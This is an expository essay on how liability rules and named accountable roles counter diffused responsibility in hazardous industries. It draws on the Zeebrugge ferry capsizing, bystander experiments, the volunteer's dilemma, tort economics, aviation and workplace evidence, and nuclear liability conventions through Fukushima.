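# Liability rules and named accountable roles as remedies for diffused responsibility in hazardous technologies

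## Why shared risks go unattended

Hazardous technologies such as ships, reactors and aircraft rarely have a single operator. They involve designers, owners, managers, crews and contractors, and usually several of these could act on a given danger, so each may leave it to the others. Dangerous industries commonly use two remedies. A liability rule settles in advance who pays for harm, which gives somebody a financial reason to prevent it. A named accountable role makes one identified person answerable for a defined part of safety. The two remedies address different causes of neglect, and either one does little when applied to the wrong cause.

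### The bow doors at Zeebrugge

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the British car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. It carried 459 passengers and 80 crew, according to *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*, an account by the shipowners' mutual insurer UK P&I Club. Water flooded in through the bow and the ship capsized within minutes. *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, puts the death toll at 193. Mr Justice Sheen's formal investigation, which reported that September, could confirm 188.

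The assistant bosun, a junior member of the deck crew, was responsible for closing the doors. He had gone to his cabin on a break and slept through the call to stations. The bosun, his immediate superior, had been working near the doors and could have closed them himself. He thought he was the last man to leave that deck, but he told Sheen's inquiry that it had never been part of his duties to close the doors or make sure somebody was there to do it. The chief officer had orders to see that the doors were secure, but he went up to the bridge believing the assistant bosun was on his way. The captain could not see the doors from where he stood. Under the company's standing orders, he was to assume that the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported otherwise, and nobody did.

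Somebody had the job, but the crew had no way to notice that he was not doing it. The accident became a major reason for the International Safety Management Code for shipping.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

The ferry shows why these three words, which people use almost interchangeably, should be kept distinct. Before an event, responsibility means a duty to see to something, and the assistant bosun had that duty for the doors. After an event, it means that the outcome can fairly be attributed to a person. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, based this second judgement on causal and volitional criteria: roughly, whether the person's act or omission helped to bring about the outcome, and whether the person acted knowingly and freely. By that test the bosun shares responsibility, because he knew the doors were open and that he had seen nobody there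 to close them, whatever his listed duties were.

Accountability is the duty to answer to someone for a result and to face consequences if the answer is inadequate. The ferry had very little of it before reaching open water. Under the standing orders, the absence of a report meant that all was well, so the assistant bosun could fail in his duty without anyone questioning him in that time.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to be punished for it. It does not always coincide with the other two. The inquiry had found fault from the car deck up to the boardroom, but a manslaughter case against the shipowner and seven individuals, including the captain, the chief officer and the assistant bosun, collapsed for lack of evidence, as the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* reported. Under civil liability, by contrast, an employer can owe compensation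 for its crew's faults even if no director personally did wrong.

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each member of a group to do less about a danger, before it causes harm, because others could act. The problem of many hands concerns judgement after the harm, when so many people contributed to it that no one of them can fairly be held responsible. Thompson coined the phrase "many hands" for government, where many officials contribute in many ways to a policy. He thought the two usual solutions, blaming whoever sits at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the organisation as a collective, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each individual had caused and intended.

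The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which no one involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The Herald case looks like fragmentation. One man missed his station, another walked past an open door, an officer left before the doors had closed, and managers wrote an order that kept the captain from learning any of this. Given time, an inquiry could work out who was responsible for each part, which it could not do in a true void.

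### What the bystander experiments found

The problem of many hands can worsen diffusion of responsibility, since a person who expects blame to be shared among many people has less to fear from doing nothing. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) gave this as one of three explanations for the conduct of witnesses to the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. The other two were that the duty to help is shared among everyone present, and that a bystander who cannot see the others may assume one of them has already acted. Newspapers had reported that 38 neighbours watched the killing and that none of them called the police, but later research has questioned this account.

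To test the idea, the experimenters put New York University students alone in small rooms for what the students thought was a group discussion of personal problems over an intercom. Only one microphone was live at a time, so the listeners could not confer. Every other voice was a recording. One was of a man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures. During his second turn he began to stammer, beg for help and choke, until the recording cut off after 125 seconds. The number of voices heard earlier led each student to believe that they were the only listener, one of two, or one of five. The experimenters timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the emergency, and stopped waiting after six minutes.

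| Listeners the student believed were present | Students tested | Reported before the fit ended | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one listener reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The groups were small, so 31% is only four of thirteen students. Still, everyone who believed they were alone eventually reported the fit, compared with 62% of those who believed that four others were listening. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these students had never decided against helping but were still stuck between two unpleasant options. Personality tests, including one of social responsibility, did not predict who would act. It also made no difference when the other listener claimed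 to be a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward, though only five students heard that version. The students said afterwards that the presence of others had not affected them. If people cannot detect the effect in themselves, telling them to be more conscientious is unlikely to remove it.

The last column of the table comes from a formula in the same paper. If each of n listeners acts with probability P, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − P)^n. With the reporting rates at the end of the fit, the result is almost the same for every group size. Five hesitant listeners were about as likely to produce at least one helper by then as a single listener who felt solely responsible, but the five were slower. At 45 seconds, a lone listener had about an even chance of having helped, while the calculated chance for a group of five was zero. Such a delay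 can matter in an accident that unfolds in minutes.

Later research confirmed the bystander effect but found it weaker in some situations. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced each person's helping by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, a modest but real drop. The effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, and when the bystanders knew one another. Fischer and colleagues' explanation is that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly. In an earlier experiment led by Fischer, described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of those sitting alone went to help, compared with 6% of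 those who had company. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%.

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues coded 219 street-camera recordings of public quarrels and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help a victim in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds of some intervention by 1.10. These results don't refute the laboratory work, because Philpot and colleagues say they did not test whether an individual is less likely to help when others are present. An average scene had about 16 bystanders and fewer than four who intervened, so most of the people present did nothing, even though the victim usually got help. The definition of intervention was also broad, since a calming gesture was enough, and the footage came from inner-city areas full of bars and shops.

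How much of this applies to a plant or a ship is partly guesswork. Colleagues know one another, which should weaken the effect. But an open door below deck, or a corroded valve that has held so far, does not look like an emergency to someone walking past, and people in the experiments were most inclined to wait when the situation was unclear and undramatic. The Herald's captain also could not see whether anyone had acted, as bystanders in a street can.

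### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, showed that hesitation can arise among people who calculate coolly, without any psychological quirk, and connected the result to Darley and Latané's work. In the version described by Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, n players learn at the same moment of a task that needs at least one volunteer. Anyone who volunteers loses c. If at least one player volunteers, everyone receives a benefit b, which is larger than c. If nobody volunteers, nobody receives anything.

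No player has a choice that is best whatever the others do. A player who expects someone else to act should stay idle and collect b without incurring c, but a player who expects everyone else to stay idle should act, because b − c is better than nothing. The game therefore has n solutions in which exactly one player acts and the others stay idle, but nothing in the game determines which player acts.

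Without a way to select, identical players can only all behave alike, which means that each acts with some probability. Let q be the probability that a given player stays idle. Acting yields b − c for certain. Staying idle yields b unless all n − 1 others are idle too, so it is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. Players will mix between the two only if the two are worth the same, and setting them equal gives q^(n−1) = c/b. The chance that all n players stay idle is q^n, which works out as

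(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

Suppose that acting costs a fifth of what each player gains from it, so that c/b = 0.2.

| Players | Chance that a given player acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody does the job rises towards 20%, the ratio of cost to benefit, even though each member would rather do it than see it left undone.

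The evidence supports the prediction that individuals act less in larger groups, but not the prediction that nobody is more likely to help. The seizure experiment, using Darley and Latané's formula, shows no rise in the chance that nobody helps, and the camera footage suggests that it falls. Real people seem to volunteer more than the model's players, and outside the laboratory they often get a second chance when they see that the task is still undone. The model is more useful for showing the effect of naming one person to act. If b is 10 and c is 2, every player in the mixed solution can expect 8. If the group names one player, that player acts and gets 8, while everyone else gets 10. Nobody is worse off, and no penalty is necessary, because a named player who doesn't act gets nothing.

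### When a name is enough and when it is not

That last step depends on b being larger than c for the person who must act. Where this holds, the group's failure is one of coordination. Someone would gladly deal with the danger, and all that is missing is common knowledge of who should, which naming a person supplies. Closing the Herald's doors was a task of this kind, since it took little effort and the crew's own lives depended on it. The ferry also shows that a named role needs a check. Once the job belonged to the assistant bosun, everyone else could stop thinking about it, so the arrangement was only as good as the crew's means of finding out that he was absent. A rule that the captain must hear "doors closed" before sailing would have provided that means with almost no effort.

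A failure of incentive looks similar from outside because nobody acts, but the costs and benefits are different. Suppose five rival companies make the same hazardous product. Each can adopt a precaution that costs it 10 million a year in testing and delay and prevents 40 million a year in expected harm. Half of that harm would fall on the public. The other half would fall on the industry through lost trust and sales, at 4 million for each company, whichever of them caused the accident.

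A company that adopts the precaution pays the full 10 million and gets back 4 million, a loss of 6 million. The loss is the same whether its rivals are careful or careless, so each company does best to skip the precaution. If all five adopted it, each would pay 10 million and be spared 20 million, a gain of 10 million, and the public would be spared 100 million. Every manager may understand this and still have no reason to go first.

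Appointing a safety director at each company does not change these numbers. A competent director whose job is to serve the shareholders would calculate that the precaution loses the company 6 million and advise against it. If the law instead makes the company that causes an accident pay for all of the harm, skipping the precaution saves that company 10 million but exposes it to 40 million in expected damages. Liability for any share of the harm above a quarter, the ratio of 10 to 40, is enough to make the precaution worthwhile, provided the company can pay and a court can trace the harm to it.

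Liability rules and named roles overlap in practice because a named role can carry its own penalties. A director who could lose a licence, a bonus or their liberty over a skipped precaution has a personal reason to insist on it, even if the company has no financial reason to take it. The penalty creates that incentive, and naming the director lets the authorities know whom to penalise. Naming a director who faces no penalty, or who faces one but has no power to spend money or stop work, leaves the company's financial incentives unchanged.

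Many accidents involve failures of both coordination and incentive. Before the Herald sank, captains in the same fleet had asked the company for bridge lights to show whether the bow doors were shut, and managers had refused. The crew's confusion on the evening of 6 March was a failure of coordination. The refusal of the lights is harder to classify. The company would have paid for them while the passengers bore most of the danger, which suggests a failure of incentive. But the lights would have cost the company far less than losing a ship, and quite possibly no manager ever compared the two costs.

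## How liability rules decide who takes precautions

The economic analysis of accident law starts by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, a comparison the Herald's managers may never have made. Liability rules differ in how much of that harm the party deciding on the precaution must pay for.

### How much care, and how much activity

Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L the loss if an accident happens. Society bears both the spending and the expected loss, so it does best at the value of x that minimises

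x + p(x)L.

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) compared the two main liability rules by this kind of standard, combining p(x) and L into a single expected loss. Suppose an accident would cost 1,000 and a company has three options.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Company's cost under strict liability | Company's cost under negligence |
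|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Basic | 30 | 5% | 50 | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| Extra | 60 | 3% | 30 | 90 | 90 | 60 |

Basic care is best for society. Under strict liability the company pays for its precautions and for all the harm, so its costs are the same as society's and it chooses basic care. Under negligence it pays for harm only if it took less than reasonable care, which a well-informed court would set at the basic level. Spending 30 on basic care frees the company from liability, and spending 30 more gains it nothing, so it again chooses basic care.

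The rules differ in who bears the remaining expected harm of 50. Suppose the company's operation earns 60 before any spending on safety. Under negligence, the company clears 30 after that spending and keeps operating, although its neighbours suffer an expected harm of 50. Under strict liability, it would lose 20, so it shuts the operation down, which is better for society. Shavell's example was a careful driver who goes out on a whim. A court judging negligence considers how the person drove, but not whether the trip was worth making. In a competitive market, the same error distorts prices. Under negligence, taxi firms that take due care don't pay for the pedestrians they still injure, so fares are too low and people take too many rides.

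This is the main economic argument for strict liability where even careful operation leaves a large risk. American courts usually reserve the rule for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) later argued that requiring an activity to be uncommon is a mistake, because some common activities are dangerous enough to warrant strict liability.

When victims can also affect the risk, no rule works perfectly. If drivers pay for every accident in which the pedestrian was careful, pedestrians will cross carefully but walk too much. Shavell proved that no liability rule can bring both sides to the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity matters more. A householder can do almost nothing to reduce the risk of a plane crashing into the house, which favours strict liability for the airline.

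Shavell assumed that courts measure care without error, that litigation costs nothing and that everyone is risk-neutral. The table also assumes a single company, but hazardous industries usually involve several.

### Sharing the bill among several firms

Suppose that five firms work on one site and that any one of them could take a precaution that costs 30 and cuts expected harm by 100. If the firms are strictly liable and split the damages equally, a firm that takes the precaution spends 30 but saves only its fifth of the 100, which is 20. It would lose 10, so no firm acts, and together they forgo a gain of 70. If one firm is liable for the whole loss, it saves 100 by spending 30, so it takes the precaution.

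With n firms, each saves 100/n from the precaution, which exceeds its cost of 30 only if there are three firms or fewer. Even three firms may fail to take it, because each would save only about 33 and would rather another firm paid. This is the volunteer's dilemma with a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.9, and by the formula given earlier, the chance that nobody acts is 85%.

Economists have studied the same difficulty in teams. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, considered workers who produce something together and divide the proceeds. In the version in Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, only the team's total output is observable and the members' shares must add up to that total. A member who works harder makes all of the extra effort but receives only part of what it produces. No division of the proceeds can fix this, because the members cannot each receive the whole.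 Holmstrom's remedy was to have an outsider run a scheme in which the payments do not add up to the output.

In accident law, that would mean charging each of the five firms for the full harm, so the state would collect five times what the victims lost. Each firm would then have 100 to save by acting, but the firms could still wait for one another, and the same formula gives a 22% chance that nobody acts. Putting the whole loss on one firm removes that risk and doesn't require a court to justify collecting 500 for a harm of 100. Holmstrom's remedy also doesn't generally work when team members dislike risk, as Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*. He found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one when output is low, succeeds in more cases than any other contract in which the payments to members add up to the team's output.

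A negligence rule avoids the dilution if the court is well informed. Suppose the precaution is a valve on one firm's pipe, and investigators can tell whether the firm fitted it. If the valve is missing, only that firm was careless and only it pays, so it weighs the valve's cost of 30 against the full expected harm of 150, even with four other firms on the site. The court can judge each firm's own conduct, whereas nobody could observe what each member of Holmstrom's team did.

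The dilution returns when the court cannot tell whether a firm took the precaution. An explosion may have destroyed the valve, or the precaution may leave no trace, as with an engineer's attention during a night shift. If the court excuses every firm for lack of proof, no firm has a reason to take the precaution. If it divides the loss among all of them, each firm again saves only 20 by taking it.

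### Joint and several liability, and employers

When a court finds several wrongdoers liable, joint and several liability allows the victim to collect the whole loss from any one of them, who can usually recover the others' shares afterwards. Under proportionate liability, each owes only its own share. Suppose a large contractor is 10% to blame for a loss of 1,000 and a small one is 90% to blame. If both can pay, they end up paying 100 and 900 under either rule. If the small contractor has no money, the victim gets 100 under proportionate liability and 1,000 under joint and several liability.

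Joint and several liability therefore does not prevent the dilution on its own, because five solvent firms that split the loss equally afterwards still bear only a fifth each. The rule changes who loses when one wrongdoer cannot pay. According to *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, one justification for the rule is that it makes one wrongdoer the insurer of another. The large contractor then has a reason to check whom it works with, which is useful if it can see how its partners behave. If it cannot, it may pay far more than its own conduct warrants while the small contractor remains undeterred.

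*Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) is an early economic analysis of accidents with several wrongdoers. Kornhauser and Revesz (1989) examined how to divide the damages among them. In the case of firms that share a waste dump, each firm decides how much to dump by weighing its own benefit against the share of the total loss the law assigns to it. The central conclusion of a later survey chapter, *Joint Tortfeasors*, is that neither joint and several liability nor non-joint liability is better in every case, and that their effect on deterrence depends on how solvent the defendants are.

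Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for its employees' faults, which addresses a similar shortage of money inside a company. The Herald's assistant bosun could never have paid for the loss of a ferry, so the threat of damages would have added little to his reasons for closing the doors. His employer could pay far more, and it also wrote the standing orders, set the rosters and decided whether to fit the lights. Liability for the crew's faults gives the employer a reason to improve all of these, but it still has to turn that incentive into instructions, checks and discipline for the people at the doors. The rule usually does not cover independent contractors, which can make it attractive to hire an outside firm for dangerous work.

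### The cheapest cost avoider, and contracts

If one party should bear the whole loss, the law must choose which one. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should aim to reduce the sum of accident losses, prevention costs and the cost of running the system. He proposed placing the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. Like a named role, this test picks out one party to act. If one of the five firms could fit the valve for 30 and the others would have to spend 50, the first firm should bear the loss.

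Companies can often use contracts to move liability from where the law puts it. If the law puts the loss on a firm that would have to spend 50 to prevent it, that firm can pay 40 to the one that can fit a valve for 30, which leaves each of them 10 better off. Contracts can correct badly placed liability in this way when the parties are few and know one another. The five firms sharing a loss could likewise agree to contribute 6 each and save 20 each, although each would do even better by refusing and letting the other four pay.

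Contracts can also undo a good placement of liability. If the firm that controls the valve has enough bargaining power, it may require a subcontractor to indemnify it (cover its losses) for any accident. The subcontractor then pays even though it does not control the valve. A shrewd subcontractor will charge more for this risk, but unless it charges less when the valve is fitted, the firm saves nothing by fitting it.

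Shavell left bargaining between injurers and victims out of his model, because an injurer can hardly negotiate with every stranger it might hurt. For customers, he showed that the liability rule makes no difference if diners know how risky each restaurant is, because a dangerous restaurant has to charge less. If they know only the average risk, a careful restaurant cannot charge more, so without liability no restaurant has a reason to be careful. The case for imposing liability by law is therefore strongest when the victims are strangers, or are customers or workers who cannot tell safe firms from dangerous ones.

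### Evidence from small aircraft

In 1994 the United States Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft were more than 18 years old. Before the act, owners could sue over aircraft built decades earlier. Manufacturers could not redesign planes that were already flying, so any sudden change in accidents among the older planes had to result largely from what their owners and pilots did.

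Helland and Tabarrok used the 18-year limit to study this group in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012). Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. They found that removing the makers' liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's summary in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

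In an earlier version, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They compared accidents before and after the act and on either side of the age limit, controlling for the aircraft's model, age, year of manufacture and type of use. Their preferred estimate was an 11% fall in accidents, from a base of about 7.4 a year per thousand aircraft. The estimate was almost the same when they used only aircraft that turned 18 after 1994. They found no fall when they repeated the analysis as if the act had passed in 1987, which makes it less likely that something else about an aircraft's eighteenth year explains the result.

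Owners also changed their behaviour. The share of older aircraft in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, already rare, fell by about two thirds. Pilots became more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Helland and Tabarrok measured these habits in accidents that investigators had blamed on weather alone, reasoning that such accidents strike careful and careless pilots about equally.

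The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 2008 estimate was a 19% fall if accident risk changes in a straight line with an aircraft's age, and a 10% to 12% fall if it follows a curve. A comparison of only 17- and 19-year-old aircraft gave an estimated fall of 15%, which was not statistically significant. In the earlier version, the whole reduction was also among minor accidents, which make up only 12% of the total. This implied that minor accidents had almost vanished, a change Helland and Tabarrok themselves thought too large. In Tabarrok's summary of the published version, major accidents without mechanical failure fell as well. It is therefore hard to say how many lives the act saved.

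In a close parallel from Shavell's 1980 article, a man who expects the maker of his power mower to pay for his injuries has no reason to mow less often. The aircraft results show that this effect on users can be large. But because the designs were already fixed, the study could not measure whether the threat of lawsuits leads makers to design safer planes. Helland and Tabarrok also cautioned against applying the result to other products, since aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have a lot of safety information.

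Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found another way manufacturers' liability could make flying more dangerous. The industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and Nelson and Drews concluded that this cut sales of new aircraft by 90%. Owners kept their old planes longer, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by an estimated 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers also turned to homebuilt aircraft, which have worse safety records.

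This conflicts with the simple theory that including the cost of accidents in the price of a dangerous activity reduces the activity to its proper level. The theory works less well when customers can switch to something more dangerous that does not carry the same liability. However, the estimate assumes that liability caused the collapse in sales, and other things could also have reduced demand during that period.

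### Evidence from workplaces

Workers' compensation covers employees injured on the job regardless of fault, and employers usually pay for it through insurance. It works much like strict liability with capped damages. Forty-three American states adopted it between 1911 and 1921 (Fishback and Kantor, 2000, *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*). Before that, an injured worker had to prove negligence, and even then the employer could avoid liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, that a fellow employee had caused the accident, or that the worker had also been careless. Some states had already weakened these defences through employers' liability laws.

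Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, used a 1982 household survey and new federal data on deaths at work to examine how death rates varied with the generosity of benefits. They estimated that death rates would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation. Higher benefits could make workers less careful, but the incentive they gave employers to improve safety was stronger. In *Social Insurance in Market Contexts* (1992), Moore and Viscusi attributed this to the link between a firm's safety record and what the programme costs it. An employer with a fixed premium has much less to gain from preventing accidents.

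The 20% figure is a projection from differences in benefits, not an observation of what happened when a state abolished the programme. States with generous benefits may differ from others in ways that also affect safety. The finding also applies to deaths, whereas Fishback and Kantor report that most modern studies find more non-fatal injuries when benefits rise. Some of that increase may come from workers reporting injuries they would once have kept to themselves.

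Coal mining gave the opposite result for deaths too. Fishback's 1987 study, which Fishback and Kantor describe together with his 1992 update, used death rates from the 23 leading coal states between 1903 and 1930. It accounted for mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines, working days and strikes. Buffum repeated the analysis in 1992 with a sample he built independently. He also reanalysed data from Chelius's earlier study of machinery deaths in 26 states between 1900 and 1940, and studied a 1906 federal liability law for railroads.

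| Workplace and study | Employers' liability laws | Workers' compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Coal, Fishback 1987 | Deaths 17% higher | 20% to 23% higher in states with a public insurance fund; smaller and not significant elsewhere |
| Coal, Fishback 1992 | 20% higher | 28% higher |
| Coal, Buffum 1992 | 25% higher | 19% higher |
| Machinery, Chelius 1976 | Lower | Lower |
| Machinery, Buffum's reanalysis | No result reported | Lower, but not significant in some versions |
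| Railroads, Buffum 1992 | Lower | Not studied |

A 20% increase in the death rate in coal mining meant about one extra death a year for every 965 miners. Fishback and Kantor attribute the increase to how miners worked. Miners earned by the ton, often alone in distant parts of the mine, and lost money when they stopped to prop up the roof. Under the old rules, a miner hurt by a roof fall was likely to get little or nothing, because the employer could blame his carelessness. Once compensation was assured, miners had more reason to work faster and prop later. Employers could have prevented this only by hiring many more supervisors to walk from room to room, and paying the claims was cheaper. In a factory, by contrast, a foreman could watch dozens of workers from a catwalk, and a guard over a moving blade protected people whether or not they were paying attention.

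This fits Calabresi's idea well, since deaths rose where the law moved the loss away from the party that could prevent accidents most cheaply. But Fishback and Kantor offered the explanation after seeing the results, and they describe the rise in coal deaths as perplexing. They could not rule out that mines reported deaths more completely under the new laws. In the machinery studies, Chelius divided deaths by the whole labour force, which is a poor measure of how many hours people spent near machines.

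Employers also passed part of the cost the law had placed on them to their workers. Fishback and Kantor found that non-union workers in coal and lumber paid for some of their new benefits through lower wages, while union members mostly avoided this. They reasoned that lower wages do not generally remove the employer's reason to prevent accidents, because each accident avoided still saves the employer money.

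### When direct regulation does better

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that decide whether liability or regulation is the better way to control a risk. The first is who knows more about the risk. A company usually knows its own plant better than an official does and can find a cheaper precaution than any rulebook would prescribe, which favours liability. Regulation does better when a public authority knows more, as it may when the evidence comes from research or from accidents across a whole industry.

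Liability also weakens when a company could not pay for the harm in full, because any loss beyond its assets costs it nothing extra. It weakens too when victims might not sue, because the company then expects to pay for less of the harm. Victims may not know what injured them, or may be unable to show which of several firms was responsible. The harm may also appear too late to influence the people who made the decision. Econlib, an online economics reference, gives the example of asbestos, where lawsuits came several decades after workers first breathed the dust.

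The last factor is the cost of running the system, which favors liability. Courts are expensive, but they are needed only when somebody has been hurt, while a regulator has to inspect careful and careless operators alike. This advantage is greatest when accidents are small and frequent and have obvious causes. For an accident that may happen once in a generation and could cause more damage than the operator can pay for, a safety rule applies in advance and does not depend on the operator surviving to pay.

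## Nuclear law places all liability on the plant operator

Serious reactor accidents are rare and ruinous, which favours regulation. Governments created safety regulators for nuclear power, but from the late 1950s they also wrote special liability laws for it. Most of these laws use channelling, which places all liability for an accident on the company that operates the plant and exempts the firms that designed, built, supplied or serviced it. A court therefore doesn't have to divide responsibility among the many parties involved.

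### A claim from start to finish

Two treaties set the pattern for nuclear liability law. Most Western European countries belong to the Paris Convention of 1960, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 has members mainly elsewhere. In April 2026 the Paris rules covered about 92 operating reactors and the Vienna rules about 78, according to *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. The current Paris text is in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022).

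Suppose a valve fails at a reactor and the fallout ruins the crops of a farmer in a neighboring country that is also party to the Paris Convention. Under ordinary law, she might have to find out whether the operator, the valve's maker or a maintenance contractor had been careless. Under the convention, she has to prove only that the accident caused her loss. The operator is strictly liable, except for accidents caused by war or insurrection.

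The farmer can claim only against the operator, which the national authority has designated in advance, or against its insurer if national law allows it. The valve's maker owes her nothing, even if the valve was defective. She has to sue in the country where the accident happened, and the courts there must treat her like a local victim. Under the original treaties, she generally has ten years to sue. A country may also set a shorter deadline that runs from when she discovers the damage, but it must allow at least two years under Paris or three under Vienna. Because radiation can cause illness long after exposure, some later treaties allow up to 30 years for bodily injury claims.

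The operator must hold insurance or other financial security, so there should be money to pay claims. Under amendments that took effect in 2022, each country in the Paris Convention must make the operator liable for at least €700 million per accident, or as little as €70 million for a low-risk installation. The 1960 version capped liability at about $21 million in today's money. In countries that also belong to the supplementary Brussels Convention, the state where the plant stands adds €500 million and the member states together add €300 million, for a total of €1.5 billion. The amended Vienna Convention lets countries limit the operator's liability to about $420 million. Countries may set higher limits or none at all, and Germany has none.

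After paying compensation, the operator can recover money from the valve's maker only if their contract expressly allows it. The operator can also recover from an individual who caused the accident on purpose, but not from that individual's employer. The treaty therefore excludes vicarious liability as well as product liability.

### Why governments and suppliers wanted this

Early reactor projects risked an accident of unknown size, which ordinary insurance could not cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to make sure there would be money for victims and to remove a barrier to private companies, which feared enormous claims, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

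The Paris countries gave similar reasons in the treaty's official commentary, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020). They reasoned that victims of an accident would struggle to establish which of several possible parties was at fault. They also regarded operators as best placed to keep their plants safe, which is close to Calabresi's case for putting the loss on the cheapest cost avoider. But the rules were also partly a way to get an industry built, since the countries listed the exemption of builders and suppliers as an aim in its own right and did not want to expose operators to "an excessive liability burden".

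The insurance argument was that making only one party liable allows a larger policy. Suppose the world's insurers are willing to risk €700 million on one reactor. If an operator and nine suppliers could all face claims for the same accident, each would need its own policy, and the insurers could offer each only €70 million. If only the operator is liable, they can offer it the whole €700 million. The same reasoning explains the bar on recovering from suppliers, who would otherwise have to insure against a loss that the operator's policy already covers.

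### The American version

The Price-Anderson Act achieves a similar result differently. According to the World Nuclear Association, the Act uses economic channelling because state laws forbid legal channelling. A victim may still hold a reactor manufacturer legally liable, but the operator's cover pays. A court can therefore examine the manufacturer's conduct without the manufacturer bearing the cost, at least until the cover runs out.

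The cover has two layers, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025, gives the amounts. The owner buys a $500 million private policy for each site. The annual premium averaged about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor. If damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme contribute to the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay nothing into this second layer until an accident happens. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the charge is the same for every large reactor, so the owner of the reactor that failed pays no more per reactor than the other owners.

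| Damage to the public | Paid by the site's private policy | Paid by all reactor owners | Charge per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $500 million | $2.5 billion | $26 million |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion | $100 million |
| $15.5 billion | $500 million | $15 billion | $158 million |

If that is not enough, a surcharge of up to 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor, adds about $750 million, bringing the total to roughly $16.3 billion. Beyond that point, Congress must decide whether to provide more. According to the World Nuclear Association, the second layer would take more than six years to collect in full because owners pay it in annual instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor.

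This arrangement provides far more compensation than the European minimum. But it has the same incentive problem as the five firms that split their damages equally, with 95 shares instead of five. If poor emergency planning turns a $3 billion accident into a $4 billion one, the owner of a single reactor pays only about $10.5 million of the extra billion. The arrangement does give every owner a financial reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country, and the industry's insurers and peer inspection system build on that.

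### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The American scheme has faced one large test, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. According to the NRC, insurers were ready to help by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. The insurers advanced living expenses to families who left, and asked them to return any unspent money, which came to several thousand dollars. They also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

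The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer. Families received help without having to prove that anyone was at fault, but lawsuits continued until 2003, 24 years after the accident. The reactor building contained almost all of the radioactive material, so claims never grew large enough to test the charge on other owners.

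In March 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and several reactors melted down. Japanese law already placed exclusive and unlimited liability on the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), but required it to hold only ¥120 billion in financial security, which was less than the damage. The law let the government excuse an operator after an exceptional natural disaster, but Tepco remained liable.

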